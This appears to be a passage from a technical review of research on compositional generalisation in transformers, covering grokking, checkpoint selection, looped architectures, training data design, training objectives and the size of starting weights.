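A much shorter run, with added questions that paired isolated facts with chained ones, produced a network that used new facts as well as the one that had grokked. He and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between data and computing time. With few two-step questions, training may have to continue until the network groks, but with enough of them, it can stop once the network has fit the data.

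The shorter run used different data, so it doesn't show that the original run could be stopped early without any drawback. The researchers chose the added questions by checking which isolated facts appeared in the test, and in which position. With these questions added, every fact in the test had appeared in the same position in a training question. The combinations were still new, but the test no longer measured systematic generalisation. The result is less useful to someone who doesn't know which facts a model will need to combine.

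Even after the long delay, the networks had not learned a rule that applied to every fact. They could use a newly taught fact as the second step of a question only after another long delay or many more training questions about the new facts.

### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Researchers often use early stopping, which ends a run when results stop improving on a validation set, a group of examples set aside for such decisions. They also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one with the best validation result. If the validation set is in-distribution, neither method tests whether the network has learned a heuristic or a compositional solution.

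This problem was known before the work on structural grokking. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) showed that changing basic settings could make ordinary transformers do much better on several tests of systematic generalisation. On two of these tests, COGS and PCFG, one of the helpful changes was to early stopping, so some earlier failures were partly due to the stopping rule. The paper calls validation on ID data "problematic" and argues that researchers need a separate validation set for systematic generalisation.

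When to stop training and which checkpoint to keep are separate decisions. *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that the ranking of validation criteria for ordinary classification tasks changed substantially depending on whether they were used to end training or to choose a checkpoint afterwards. The distinction is even more important for composition. Stopping when OOD accuracy has not improved for a while would end a run like He's long before the late rise, while always keeping the last checkpoint would discard the best ones in a run like Zhang and Chen's.

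A safer approach is to set the length of the run in advance, save checkpoints throughout, and choose among them later. Zhang and Chen tried this by randomly splitting their 2,000 OOD questions in half, using one half to choose among checkpoints saved every 100 epochs and the other to measure accuracy. For the six runs trained on every token, the chosen checkpoints averaged 81%, compared with 49% at the end of training. In one run, the figures were 94% and 39%.

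Splitting the questions also avoids an inflated score. If OOD accuracy fluctuates, the highest of many measurements will be partly luck, so the questions used to pick a checkpoint shouldn't also be used to score it.

But an OOD validation set helps only if it resembles the combinations that matter. In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy fell short of the best checkpoint from the same run by 9.26 percentage points on average, and those chosen by OOD accuracy fell short by 9.97 points. Their OOD validation set contained a single unseen combination of attributes, which may be why it did no better. On one data set, a network averaged 81% on the validation combinations and only 25% on the test combinations. Zhang and Chen's two halves, by contrast, contained the same kind of question about the same graph. A validation set for composition therefore needs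 many different unseen combinations, and even then a high score on it does not guarantee success on other kinds of combinations.

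## Why can a network chain some facts but not others, and which architectures remove the limit?

A standard transformer that has learned to chain facts still fails when the second fact appeared in training only by itself. The usual explanation is that each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in one layer isn't available in another. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this depth-local storage.

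Suppose Michelle's birth year is an isolated fact, and the question is when Barack's wife was born:

1. The lower layers find that Barack's wife is Michelle.
2. The lower layers also hold Michelle's birth year, because training included it as a question of its own. But the computation only moves upwards, so the network can't send "Michelle" back to them.
3. The upper layers therefore have to look up the birth year in their own weights.
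4. The upper layers don't contain it. No training question used this fact as a second step, so storing another copy there would not have lowered the loss.

### Removing facts from the second position

If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to make a fact unusable as a second step without affecting its other uses. Ye and colleagues removed every training question in which certain facts came second, but kept the questions in which those facts came first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts as a second step, while its accuracy on all other questions did not change. The result was the same when the training set also included every fact by itself, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the failure.

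Three-step questions follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues tested every arrangement of chained and isolated facts. Among questions with an isolated fact, accuracy rose significantly only when that fact came first and the other two were chained. Each later step seems to need its own copy of the facts.

The limit also appears in ordinary language. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small language models on them from scratch. Some people also appeared in two-step sentences, while the others, along with their friends and enemies, appeared only in single facts.

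None of nine ways of presenting the extra training data raised two-step accuracy for the second group above 2%. In one of the clearest cases, a model correctly answered 99% of single questions about these people but only 1% of two-step questions. It correctly answered 77% of two-step questions about people who had appeared in two-step sentences, but it may have recalled some of those answers, since the sentences could already have contained them. The failure on the second group is therefore more informative than this success, although it doesn't show which of the two steps failed.

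### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer doesn't need a second copy of each fact, because the layers that find Michelle can look up her birth year on the next pass. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by training a stack of four layers and passing the input through it one, two, four or eight times, with the same number of weights each time. Their data matched Wang's in size and make-up.

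With a single pass, the network is a standard transformer, and its accuracy on questions that combine two isolated facts stayed at zero. With two passes, it learned to answer them after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000. The four-pass network also learned in fewer hours, even though each update required more computation.

At 512 examples per update, 7,000 epochs are more than 4 million updates, twice as many as in Wang's longest run, but longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Kohli and colleagues report that a standard eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, stayed at zero however long they trained it.

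The network with four passes went through three stages:

- **Memorisation.** It fit the training data within roughly 100 epochs, while accuracy on new questions stayed low.
- **In-distribution generalisation.** After much more training, it learned to answer new questions about chained facts. Kohli and colleagues don't give an exact epoch for this stage.
- **Systematic generalisation.** Once in-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect, the network also learned to combine two isolated facts. The paper dates this to the order of 10,000 epochs in one place and gives 2,000 epochs for convergence in another. Even the lower figure is about 20 times as long as memorisation took.

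This last stage goes further than the last phase in Ye's standard transformer, which learned to use isolated facts only as a first step.

Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two-pass looped network with the eight-layer standard transformer. In the looped network, the bridge entity was not reliably readable during memorisation. In the second stage it became readable, and the correct answer appeared deeper in the network for chained facts. In the third stage, the same happened for isolated facts. In the standard transformer, the bridge entity also became readable for isolated facts, but the correct answer never appeared.

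The researchers then altered the start of a question, restored one original hidden state at a time, and measured how much the correct answer recovered. In the looped network, restoring the state in any layer of the first pass helped, which is evidence that the second pass uses the first pass's results. In the standard transformer, the bridge entity became readable around layer 5 for chained facts, but only from layer 7 for isolated ones.

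This suggests a second problem, which is that the network identifies the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. More training can apparently solve this problem but not the storage problem, since Zhang's standard transformer eventually learned to use isolated facts as the first step but never as the second.

### Longer chains and too many passes

Looping also helps with chains longer than those in training. For this test, Kohli and colleagues used a smaller graph with 200 entities and 10 relations. They began with single facts and two-step questions, then added chains one step longer each time the network answered 95% of held-out questions at the current length.

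One network, trained with a number of passes that varied between two and eight, needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps. Most of its training went into learning how to chain facts at all. It could then extend the method to chains of about 20 steps, with each additional step taking about 8,000 updates or fewer.

Networks could also handle chains longer than any in training, but only if they made more passes at test time. Among networks trained on chains of up to 12 steps, those trained with six passes reached 14 steps and those trained with eight reached 19. Extra passes at test time did not help networks trained with four or fewer.

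Too many passes made the answers worse. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong answer. This lead grew with each pass, peaked and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. When the number of passes varied during training, the lead shrank more slowly, but going beyond 15 passes still gave no further benefit. A stopping rule partly avoids the problem by ending the computation when the output has almost stopped changing and the network is confident in it.

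These results also depend on the network's starting weights. The researchers set some of them to zero so that each pass initially left its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, five runs of the same network behaved very differently from one another, and one didn't benefit from extra passes at all.

Such a test can easily overstate what a network has learned. In an earlier version of the experiment, networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to succeed on chains of 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states during a 60-step question, only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer, because the network was using the last few relations as a shortcut.

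This worked because several entities could lead to the same next entity. Over a long chain, paths from many starting points merge, so the last few relations can almost determine where they end. The researchers then rebuilt the graph so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one, which keeps the paths separate. All the results above on longer chains come from the rebuilt graph.

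### A bridge entity in the wrong form

A network that can access every fact may still fail to chain some of them. Fu and colleagues trained a looped transformer using the same design as Zhang and Chen, which has two separate graphs and two-step training questions about only the first. After 3,000 epochs, the network answered 71.1% of new questions about the first graph and 8.3% of questions about the second.

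The network could recall every atomic fact in a single pass. After the first pass, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100% on both graphs. But the hidden state for that entity differed from the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the input. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second. The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but on the second pass they received this hidden state instead.

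Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without any further training. Between the two passes, they replaced the state with a mixture:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most probable entity

Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The weights stayed the same, so the network must already have contained everything else it needed. The researchers then built a similar correction into a new looped transformer, DiscoLoop, which reached near-perfect accuracy in fewer training steps.

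Kohli's networks succeeded without this correction, probably because their task was easier in one respect. Their isolated and chained facts involved the same entities, so an entity in a test question could have served as a bridge between other facts during training. In Fu's second graph, no entity had ever served as a bridge. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

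Zhang and Chen's Baton also passes on the bridge entity as an input, but it lost much of its out-of-distribution accuracy when every token counted towards the loss.

### Storing the second copy through training data

Changing the training data can also solve the storage problem, without changing the architecture. Venuto and Venuto kept a standard transformer and added a second version of each atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so "Michelle, born in" also appeared as "placeholder, Michelle, born in". This moves "born in" to the position it has in a two-step question, so that training might store the fact where the second lookup needs it.

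With this format, the network learned to answer every test question that combined two isolated facts on their small graph. The researchers also varied which facts appeared in the new format, and repeated most of the tests on a graph of the size Wang used:

| Facts shown with the placeholder | Small graph | Large graph |
|---|---|---|
| All facts | full success | partial success by the end of training |
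| Isolated facts only | failure | failure |
| All chained facts and some isolated ones | partial success | failure |
| All facts, but no two-step training questions | failure, even on chained facts | not tested |

The second row shows that putting a fact in the right position is not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the chained facts connect the new format to the two-step questions, so the network learns to process both in the same way. They did not examine the network's internal states, so the idea that the format creates a second copy in the upper layers remains a hypothesis.

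They attribute the slower progress on the large graph to its lower density. Each entity has all 20 types of relation in the small graph, but only 20 of 200 in the large one. But the large graph also has ten times as many entities, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of density from that of size. Accuracy might also have kept rising with more training.

### Teaching the network that an entity is itself

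An even smaller change to the data is to add examples whose input and answer are the same entity, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle". Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that without these examples a network may treat Michelle the answer and Michelle the input as unrelated. They trained networks on single facts and these identity examples, usually without any two-step questions.

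In the simplest version, with one type of relation for each step, the networks answered nearly all two-step questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of first-step relations rose from one to nine. It fell in the same way in GPT-2 and in three newer types of transformer.

To explain both the success and the decline, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that gives equal attention to every symbol. Each symbol adds a fixed score to every possible answer:

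score of an answer = score from *h* + score from *r*₁ + score from *r*₂

This network can't look up a second fact from the result of the first. It can answer "Barack, wife, born in" only if "Barack" itself raises the score of "1964". The identity examples cause this indirectly, by training "Michelle" to raise the scores of both "Michelle" and "1964". "Barack" also has to raise the score of "Michelle", and gradient descent tends to find solutions in which different symbols share the same pattern of scores, so "Barack" ends up raising the score of "1964" too.

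When there are several first-step relations, "Barack" raises the scores of several answers. "Wife" adds the same scores whoever the question is about, so it doesn't help distinguish the correct answer from the others. A network that could only guess among *C* such answers would be right about one time in *C*.

Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 also tends to connect the subject directly to the answer, because its accuracy declined in a similar way and its output scores had a similar structure. This evidence is indirect. If they are right, the identity examples avoid the storage problem by making the second lookup unnecessary, and the resulting accuracy on new combinations comes from a shortcut.

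Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their small graph, where any of 20 relations could appear in either step, and two-step accuracy stayed at zero. They left all two-step questions out of training, so their test doesn't show whether identity examples would help a network that already chains facts. An earlier version of *Identity Bridge* by Lin, Chen and Xu found no significant benefit from adding identity examples in pretrained language models, possibly because such models can already repeat a word they have read.

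### Depth and connections

Looping adds depth without adding weights. Extra layers with their own weights may make a compositional solution harder to find. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small feed-forward networks that each draw a single picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its position.

They changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model that interprets images whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their compositional score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. They reasoned that in a network built from separate parts, a small change should alter one feature of the skull without destroying the whole.

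Ordinary training produced accurate pictures but tangled networks. The researchers then repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining parts had clearer roles, such as producing symmetrical shapes. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and dropped quickly in networks with more or fewer layers.

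Do and colleagues explain this by estimating what share of all accurate solutions are compositional. If a picture consists of *P* parts that the network combines in pairs, it needs at least

*L*\* = log₂(*P* + 1), rounded up

layers. Seven parts need three layers, and with fewer layers there is no compositional solution. Each layer beyond *L*\* divides the upper limit on the compositional share by *W*^*P*, where *W* is the number of neurons per layer. With seven parts and 20 neurons per layer, a single extra layer divides it by more than a billion.

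The calculation treats every accurate solution as equally likely, but gradient descent favors some over others. So the calculation may help explain why compositional solutions are rare, but it can't predict how often training finds them. The score also measures how well a picture survives small changes, and doesn't directly measure how well a network handles new combinations. Murty's grammar networks showed a similar peak at intermediate depths, but Kohli's looped networks learned to combine isolated facts whether they used two, four or eight passes.

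### Early shortcuts can hinder later learning

A solution with reusable parts should make related tasks easier to learn, while a shortcut may make them harder. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares BERT, a transformer with separate weights in each layer, with ALBERT, a version of it that uses the same weights in every layer, like a looped transformer.

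The networks had to work out the values of a chain of variables from shuffled clauses, such as "*a* is up", "*b* is *a* flipped" and "*c* is the same as *b*". Three versions of the task had the same structure but used different kinds of flip. The researchers trained each network on one version after another, for 100 epochs per version, with chains of four variables.

On the first version, both networks learned chains of four perfectly, but only ALBERT could continue to a fifth and sixth variable, where BERT did no better than chance. ALBERT then learned the later versions faster. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and in one of four runs it failed to learn the later versions at all. Some smaller BERT networks did benefit, with no clear relation to their size.

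Redman and colleagues examined which symbols smaller versions of the two networks attended to. ALBERT mostly attended to the preceding clause in the chain, as it would if it worked out one variable after another. BERT concentrated on a single symbol in the first clause, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the attention patterns to see whether the answers changed.

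A further experiment gives better evidence that early training can do lasting harm. Redman and colleagues trained networks to solve chains that mixed steps from several versions of the task. They either used the full mixture from the start or began with one version and gradually combined it with the others. ALBERT did about equally well both ways. BERT did worse with the gradual approach, even though its last stage of training used the full mixture. Its first solution had apparently become hard to replace. Exoo's network, by contrast, learned addition early and then reused it for sums with variables.

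Both networks almost completely forgot each version when trained on the next. Mixing in 1% of the old examples largely prevented this in the smaller networks, but they still did not combine the versions well. On mixed chains, the smaller ALBERT network reached nearly 60% on the fifth variable, compared with 85% after training on the full mixture.

### Is the late solution compositional?

The late solution in a standard transformer counts as compositional because it applies two lookups in order and can answer new questions about chained facts.

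But the network can reuse these parts only in the positions where it was trained to use them. "Michelle was born in 1964" is effectively two facts for the network, one for answering a direct question and another for completing a chain. Similarly, a network that has learned table *g* only as a first step and table *c* only as a second can apply *g* and then *c* to any input, but not *c* and then *g*, even if it has learned both tables perfectly.

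The network has therefore learned to combine two separate stores of facts, but not the general rule that any learned fact can follow any other. Longer chains show the same limitation. Kohli and colleagues trained standard transformers with up to 24 layers, and the deeper ones learned longer chains than a four-layer network, but none could handle chains longer than those it had learned. Looped networks come closer to the general rule because they can repeat a step they have already learned, though they still need the bridge entity in a usable form and a suitable number of passes.

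## Which data, objectives and starting weights favour the compositional solution?

The architecture limits which facts a network can chain, but two networks with the same architecture can still learn different solutions, depending on their training data, what they have to predict, and how large their weights are at the start.

### Varied distances favour a copying rule

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) calculated how varied the training data must be to keep a network from learning a shortcut. In their task, a trigger token appears twice among random filler tokens. After the second trigger, the network has to repeat the token that followed the first.

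In the training sequences, the same number of filler tokens, ℓ, comes before each trigger. With ℓ = 3, a sequence looks like this:

| Position | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | filler | trigger | *X* | filler | trigger | *X* (to predict) |

Two rules give the correct answer on every training sequence. The first, the positional shortcut, copies the token halfway along. If the second trigger is at position *T*, that is the token at position (*T* + 1)/2, here 5. The second rule finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. Induction heads are attention heads that follow this second rule.

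The out-of-distribution test moves the first trigger. If one filler token comes before it and five come after *X*, then *X* is at position 3, but the shortcut still copies the token at position 5. Copying is simpler than chaining facts, but the network can similarly learn either a rule that uses the sequence's content or one that only fits the layout of the training data.

Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer trained with one large step on its output weights and then one step on its attention weights. All weights start at zero, so each of the *T* = 2ℓ + 3 positions at first receives 1/*T* of the attention. A training sequence therefore strengthens both rules by an amount proportional to 1/*T*.

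The two rules add up differently across sequences. Each value of ℓ has its own positional link (from position 9 to 5, from 11 to 6, and so on), but all values strengthen the same copying rule. If *q*_ℓ is the share of training sequences with ℓ filler tokens, and *N* is the number of different trigger tokens, then

strength of the positional link for ℓ ∝ *q*_ℓ / *T*(ℓ)

strength of the copying rule ∝ (1/*N*) Σ *q*_ℓ / *T*(ℓ)

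The factor 1/*N* is there because the network has to learn copying for each trigger separately. Since *T* grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, the comparison comes down to the max-sum ratio:

*R* = max(*q*_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(*q*_ℓ/ℓ)

The network provably generalises to the out-of-distribution sequences if *R* is below a threshold proportional to 1/*N*. Above a second threshold of the same order, it fails on some of them.

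If every sequence has ℓ = 3, *R* is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, *R* is about 0.27. In an experiment with two triggers, the first data set produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5. The second produced many weak positional links, while the copying rule kept its strength.

Longer distances also help, even when the number of different values stays at six. With values from 13 to 18, *R* falls to about 0.20 because no single value stands out as much. The number of different values must grow exponentially with the number of triggers if the values start at 1, but only in proportion to *N* if they start at around *N*.

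However, long sequences take more compute to process, so Kawata and colleagues also calculated the mixture that keeps *R* at 1/*N* with the least compute. In this mixture, the share of sequences with each value of ℓ is proportional to ℓ, up to ℓ = *N*. For four triggers, 10% of sequences have ℓ = 1, 20% have ℓ = 2, 30% have ℓ = 3 and 40% have ℓ = 4.

The proof depends on a simplified network that receives the identity of the previous token along with each token. Training consists of only two steps, so the theory can't explain a long delay. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way also did better on the OOD test when the distances varied more, but the change was less sharp. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar threshold in data diversity. Below it, training ended in memorisation, and above it the network switched abruptly to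 induction heads.

### Longer chains need far more data

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of these questions a network needs in training. The researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 types of relation, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Each question started from one of 100 of these people and chained two, three or four facts.

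The table shows the smallest tested number of training questions at which accuracy on held-out questions passed 80%:

| Steps | Possible questions | Needed in direct training | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

In direct training, each extra step required about ten times as many training questions, though they made up a smaller share of all possible questions. Pretrained GPT-2 and larger versions trained from scratch also needed rapidly growing amounts of data.

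To find the cause, Yao and colleagues kept the four-step questions but allowed only one type of relation in each of the first two steps. The network then needed only 20,000 questions. The main difficulty is therefore the number of combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a chain.

The curriculum starts with two-step questions, then adds three-step and finally four-step questions. The last column of the table understates how much training data this takes, because it leaves out the easier questions. For four steps, including the 32,000 two-step and 100,000 three-step questions brings the total to 232,000, which is still less than an eighth of what direct training needed.

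The order of the questions matters too. Training on the same questions mixed together from the start gave only about 4% accuracy on four-step questions. Mixing worked better on a smaller data set, where it halved the number of four-step questions needed.

In the directly trained four-step network, the circuits for the first three bridge entities all appeared at about step 17,000. With the curriculum, the circuit for the first bridge entity formed in the first stage, and later stages built on it. Similarly, Exoo's network learned to add before it learned to fetch a variable's value.

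*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this advantage. It considers methods that learn from averages over many examples and have limited computing time. To learn a certain kind of *k*-step composition over *N* elements from final answers alone, such a method needs a number of examples that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *k*. With a curriculum that doubles the number of steps at each stage (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), a transformer can learn the same composition from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with *N* and *k*.

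Yao's test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions, so these results concern in-distribution accuracy. Similarly, a higher ratio of inferred to atomic facts made Wang's network generalise sooner on in-distribution questions but didn't help it with isolated facts.

### Which combinations the data cover

A large training set can still leave out important uses of a part. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with module coverage, which compares how often each part appears in each position in training and in the test. For sequences of *k* parts, the mismatch is

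*D* = (1/*k*) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₘ* P_test(*m* at *j*) ln [P_test(*m* at *j*) / P_train(*m* at *j*)]

where *m* is a part and *j* is a position. Suppose there are two parts, and one fills the first position in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences. That position then contributes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, to the outer sum. If the shares are equal, it contributes nothing, and if a part never appears there in training but does in the test, the mismatch is infinite. Wang's isolated facts are an extreme case, because they never appeared in either position of a two-step training question.

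Accuracy on unseen sequences fell steadily as the mismatch grew. This happened even in networks that wrote out every intermediate result.

Training data can also raise the score without teaching composition, as with the table that leaves its input unchanged. Pruthi and colleagues also built sequences from six functions on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most common letter. Different sequences often have the same effect. For example, if the most common letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and picking the most common letter give the same result in either order.

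The researchers varied how many test sequences had such an equivalent in training. The answer-only networks scored 0.4% when none did, 10% when half did, and 78% when all did.

Equivalent sequences also encouraged shortcuts in networks that wrote out their steps. These networks sometimes gave wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer, and their accuracy fell faster when coverage was uneven. Adding sequences therefore favours composition only if the new ones use the parts in different positions and produce different overall results.

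### Hiding the intermediate state

The training objective can decide the outcome even when the data stay the same. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, action L leads from each state to a randomly assigned state, and action R always undoes L.

The network has to discover this rule from examples. If L leads from state 7 to state 3, the rule implies that R leads from 3 to 7. The researchers withheld 10% of one action's transitions for testing, choosing only ones that follow from the rule and the rest of the data.

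The training examples are paths of two transitions, such as 7, L, 3, L, 12. Both objectives require the network to predict 3 and then 12, but they differ in what it sees before the second prediction:

- **Next-state training** shows it 7, L, 3, L.
- **Compositional training** shows it 7, L, L, so it has to work out the middle state itself.

Detkov and Thomson compared the objectives on transformers and three other types of network, in worlds with three kinds of rule. One action could undo another, two actions could give the same result in either order, or one action could have the same effect as two others in a row. Networks given compositional training averaged 96% on the withheld transitions, and those given next-state training scored under 1%.

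The score on the third kind of rule partly reflects an easier way to get the answer. If action C equals A followed by B, a training path may take A and then B to reach the same place as a withheld C transition. Transformers scored 92% with such paths in training and 50% without them.

When next-state transformers were wrong, 58% of their answers were the destination of a different action from the same state. For example, when asked where R leads from state 3, a network might answer with the state that L leads to. This shortcut would be correct only if both actions led to the same state, which is false for almost every state in the training data.

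Compositional training still involved a delay. In the world where R undoes L, the transformer fit all the training transitions by step 1,200 but didn't get half of the withheld transitions right until step 16,000.

### Why hiding the state works

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a linear model, which scored about 93% in this world with compositional training and 0% with next-state training. The model represents each state *s* by a list of 32 numbers, **x***ₛ*, and each action by a matrix, *M*. It applies an action by multiplying **x***ₛ* by *M*, and another matrix, *U*, converts the result into a score for every possible next state.

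The argument has four steps:

1. The path 7, L, 3, L, 12 trains *U* *M*_L *M*_L **x**₇ to give 12. A path that starts at state 3 and takes action L trains *U* *M*_L **x**₃ to give 12 as well. This encourages the model to make *M*_L **x**₇ equal to **x**₃, so that a state looks the same whether the model reads it or computes it.
2. If this holds for all training transitions, taking L and then R leads back to the original numbers: *M*_R *M*_L **x***ₛ* = **x***ₛ* for every state *s* where training includes both transitions.
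3. There are far more states than the 32 dimensions, so this is normally possible only if *M*_R *M*_L leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The model has then learned that R undoes L everywhere.
4. Suppose the transition from 3 to 7 by R is missing from training. Since **x**₃ = *M*_L **x**₇, the model computes *M*_R **x**₃ = *M*_R *M*_L **x**₇ = **x**₇, which is the correct state.

Next-state training never applies a second matrix to the result of the first, so it gives the model no reason to represent computed states and input states in the same way. One could multiply every action matrix by the same invertible matrix *G*, and *U* by its inverse, without changing any prediction:

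(*U* *G*⁻¹)(*G* *M*) **x***ₛ* = *U* *M* **x***ₛ*

Measurements support the first step of the argument, though it describes a tendency, not a guarantee. In the trained linear models, the cosine similarity between computed states and the matching input states was 0.89 with compositional training and 0.00 with next-state training. Fu's looped transformer had a related problem. It found the right bridge entity but represented it differently from an entity in the input.

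These results need not conflict with Pruthi's, where showing the intermediate results helped, because the two tests require different abilities. Pruthi's networks had to apply familiar tables in a new order, and a written intermediate result let them do one lookup at a time. Detkov and Thomson's networks had to infer a missing entry from the relations between the actions. If the middle state is visible, the network can fit every training transition by lookup without learning those relations.

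Detkov and Thomson found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on articles about renamed people. Some articles used wording like "Charity's mother was Sophie, whose father was Andrew", and others used wording like "Charity's mother's father was Andrew". On questions about grandparents in withheld cases, models trained on the first wording scored about 0%, and those trained on the second averaged 81%. But the second wording already gives the answer in other words, so this is weaker evidence of inference than the experiments with artificial worlds.

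### Where compositional training fails

Compositional training failed completely on periodicity, a rule in which repeating one action leads back to the start. If four steps of action A form a loop and training includes the first three, the network should infer that the fourth closes the loop. Transformers never made this inference, even with training paths of eight steps or, in other runs, after 1.5 million training steps.

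The missing step is A's only transition out of the last state and its only transition into the first. The network therefore has to learn about the last state as a starting point, and the first as a destination, from another action, B. In this world, B connected the states arbitrarily. Representing both actions consistently would have taken at least 1,023 dimensions, but the network had a width of 64. Accuracy rose to 99% when B was replaced with an action that does nothing, and to 96% when it was replaced with one that gives the same result whether it comes before or after A.

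The network also has difficulty when one inference depends on another. Suppose the actions are a step east and a step north on a street grid, and their order doesn't matter. If training includes three sides of a block, the fourth side follows directly. If the next block is missing two sides, and one is the side just inferred, inferring the other takes a second round. Detkov and Thomson call the number of rounds the proof depth.

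After training on paths of two transitions, transformers got 95% of withheld transitions right at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. At greater depths, they did no better than chance. Training on paths of three transitions instead raised accuracy at depth two by 43 percentage points, with the same number of training steps.

Deeper inferences also came later. With paths of four transitions, accuracy at depth one reached half its final level at step 26,000. Depths two, three and four followed at about 50,000, 102,000 and 236,000. Only 3% of correct inferences appeared before the network had made the inferences they depend on, compared with about 11% expected from timing alone. So the network seems to build later inferences on earlier ones, even though each test question is about a single transition.

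### The size of the starting weights

Sometimes the training data support two different answers to a new question, and the size of the starting weights decides between them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, set up such a case with four operations, here called A to D:

- A adds 5.
- B adds 1.
- C subtracts 2.
- D subtracts 8.

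Each training example contains a number followed by two operations, along with some irrelevant numbers. There are 16 ordered pairs of operations. For 14 of them, the training answers correctly apply both operations, so 50, A, B gives 56. The pair C, D should subtract 10, but its training answers subtract only 6. The last pair, D, C, does not appear in training.

The network could answer 50, D, C by applying the two operations, which gives 40. It could also treat D, C like its mirror image C, D, which gives 44. This shortcut is reasonable because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter, and in every other mirrored pair in training, both orders give the same answer.

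| Starting weights | Answer to 50, D, C | Likely solution |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | applies the two operations in turn |
| Larger | 44 | stores one rule for each pair, whatever its order |
| Very large, in deeper networks | unreliable, like its answers for familiar pairs | memorises separate answers |

The researchers drew each starting weight at random from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/*n*^γ, where *n* is the number of inputs to the layer. A higher γ therefore means smaller weights. In a two-layer network, γ = 0.5 led to the mirror-image answer and γ = 0.8 to the compositional one. With 400 inputs, the standard deviations are 0.05 and about 0.008, respectively.

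Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a network with small initial weights starts simple and grows more complex only as the data require. Learning the four operations is then the easiest solution, since the mirror-image solution needs ten rules, four for an operation paired with itself and six for the other pairs. With large initial weights, training can be lazy, as in Kumar's account of grokking, and the network has less need to learn shared parts.

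The attention patterns fit this account. In the network with small weights, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately. In the one with larger weights, the first layer combined the two operations with each other, and the second layer brought in the number.

The data alone don't determine which answer to D, C is correct, since a person might also conclude that the exception applies in both orders. In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), the same group removed this ambiguity by withholding both C, D and D, C. As the starting weights got smaller, the networks went from failing both the ID and OOD tests, to passing only the ID test, to passing both. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) likewise found that smaller starting weights shifted a two-layer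 transformer from memorising towards learning rules.

In the original experiment, the researchers tried nine learning rates for every combination of starting weight size, depth and seed, and kept the highest score for each of the two answers. The results therefore show what each size of starting weights makes possible, rather than what it usually produces. The researchers also compared networks on standard tests of composition. On one of these, COGS, two networks with over 99% ID accuracy differed considerably in OOD accuracy. But the better network had both smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

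### Smaller is not always better

In Ali's experiment with random permutations, by contrast, all 12 networks with moderately large starting weights reached at least 84% on unseen pairs. With weights less than half that size, only eight of 12 scored above 50%. Ali concludes that smaller starting weights can make success less reliable when training time is limited.

On Ali's scale, the moderate weights were 1.1 and the small ones 0.5. The two-layer networks of Zhang, Lin and colleagues started at 1 and about 0.17. Similar starting weights therefore favoured the shortcut in one task and composition in the other.

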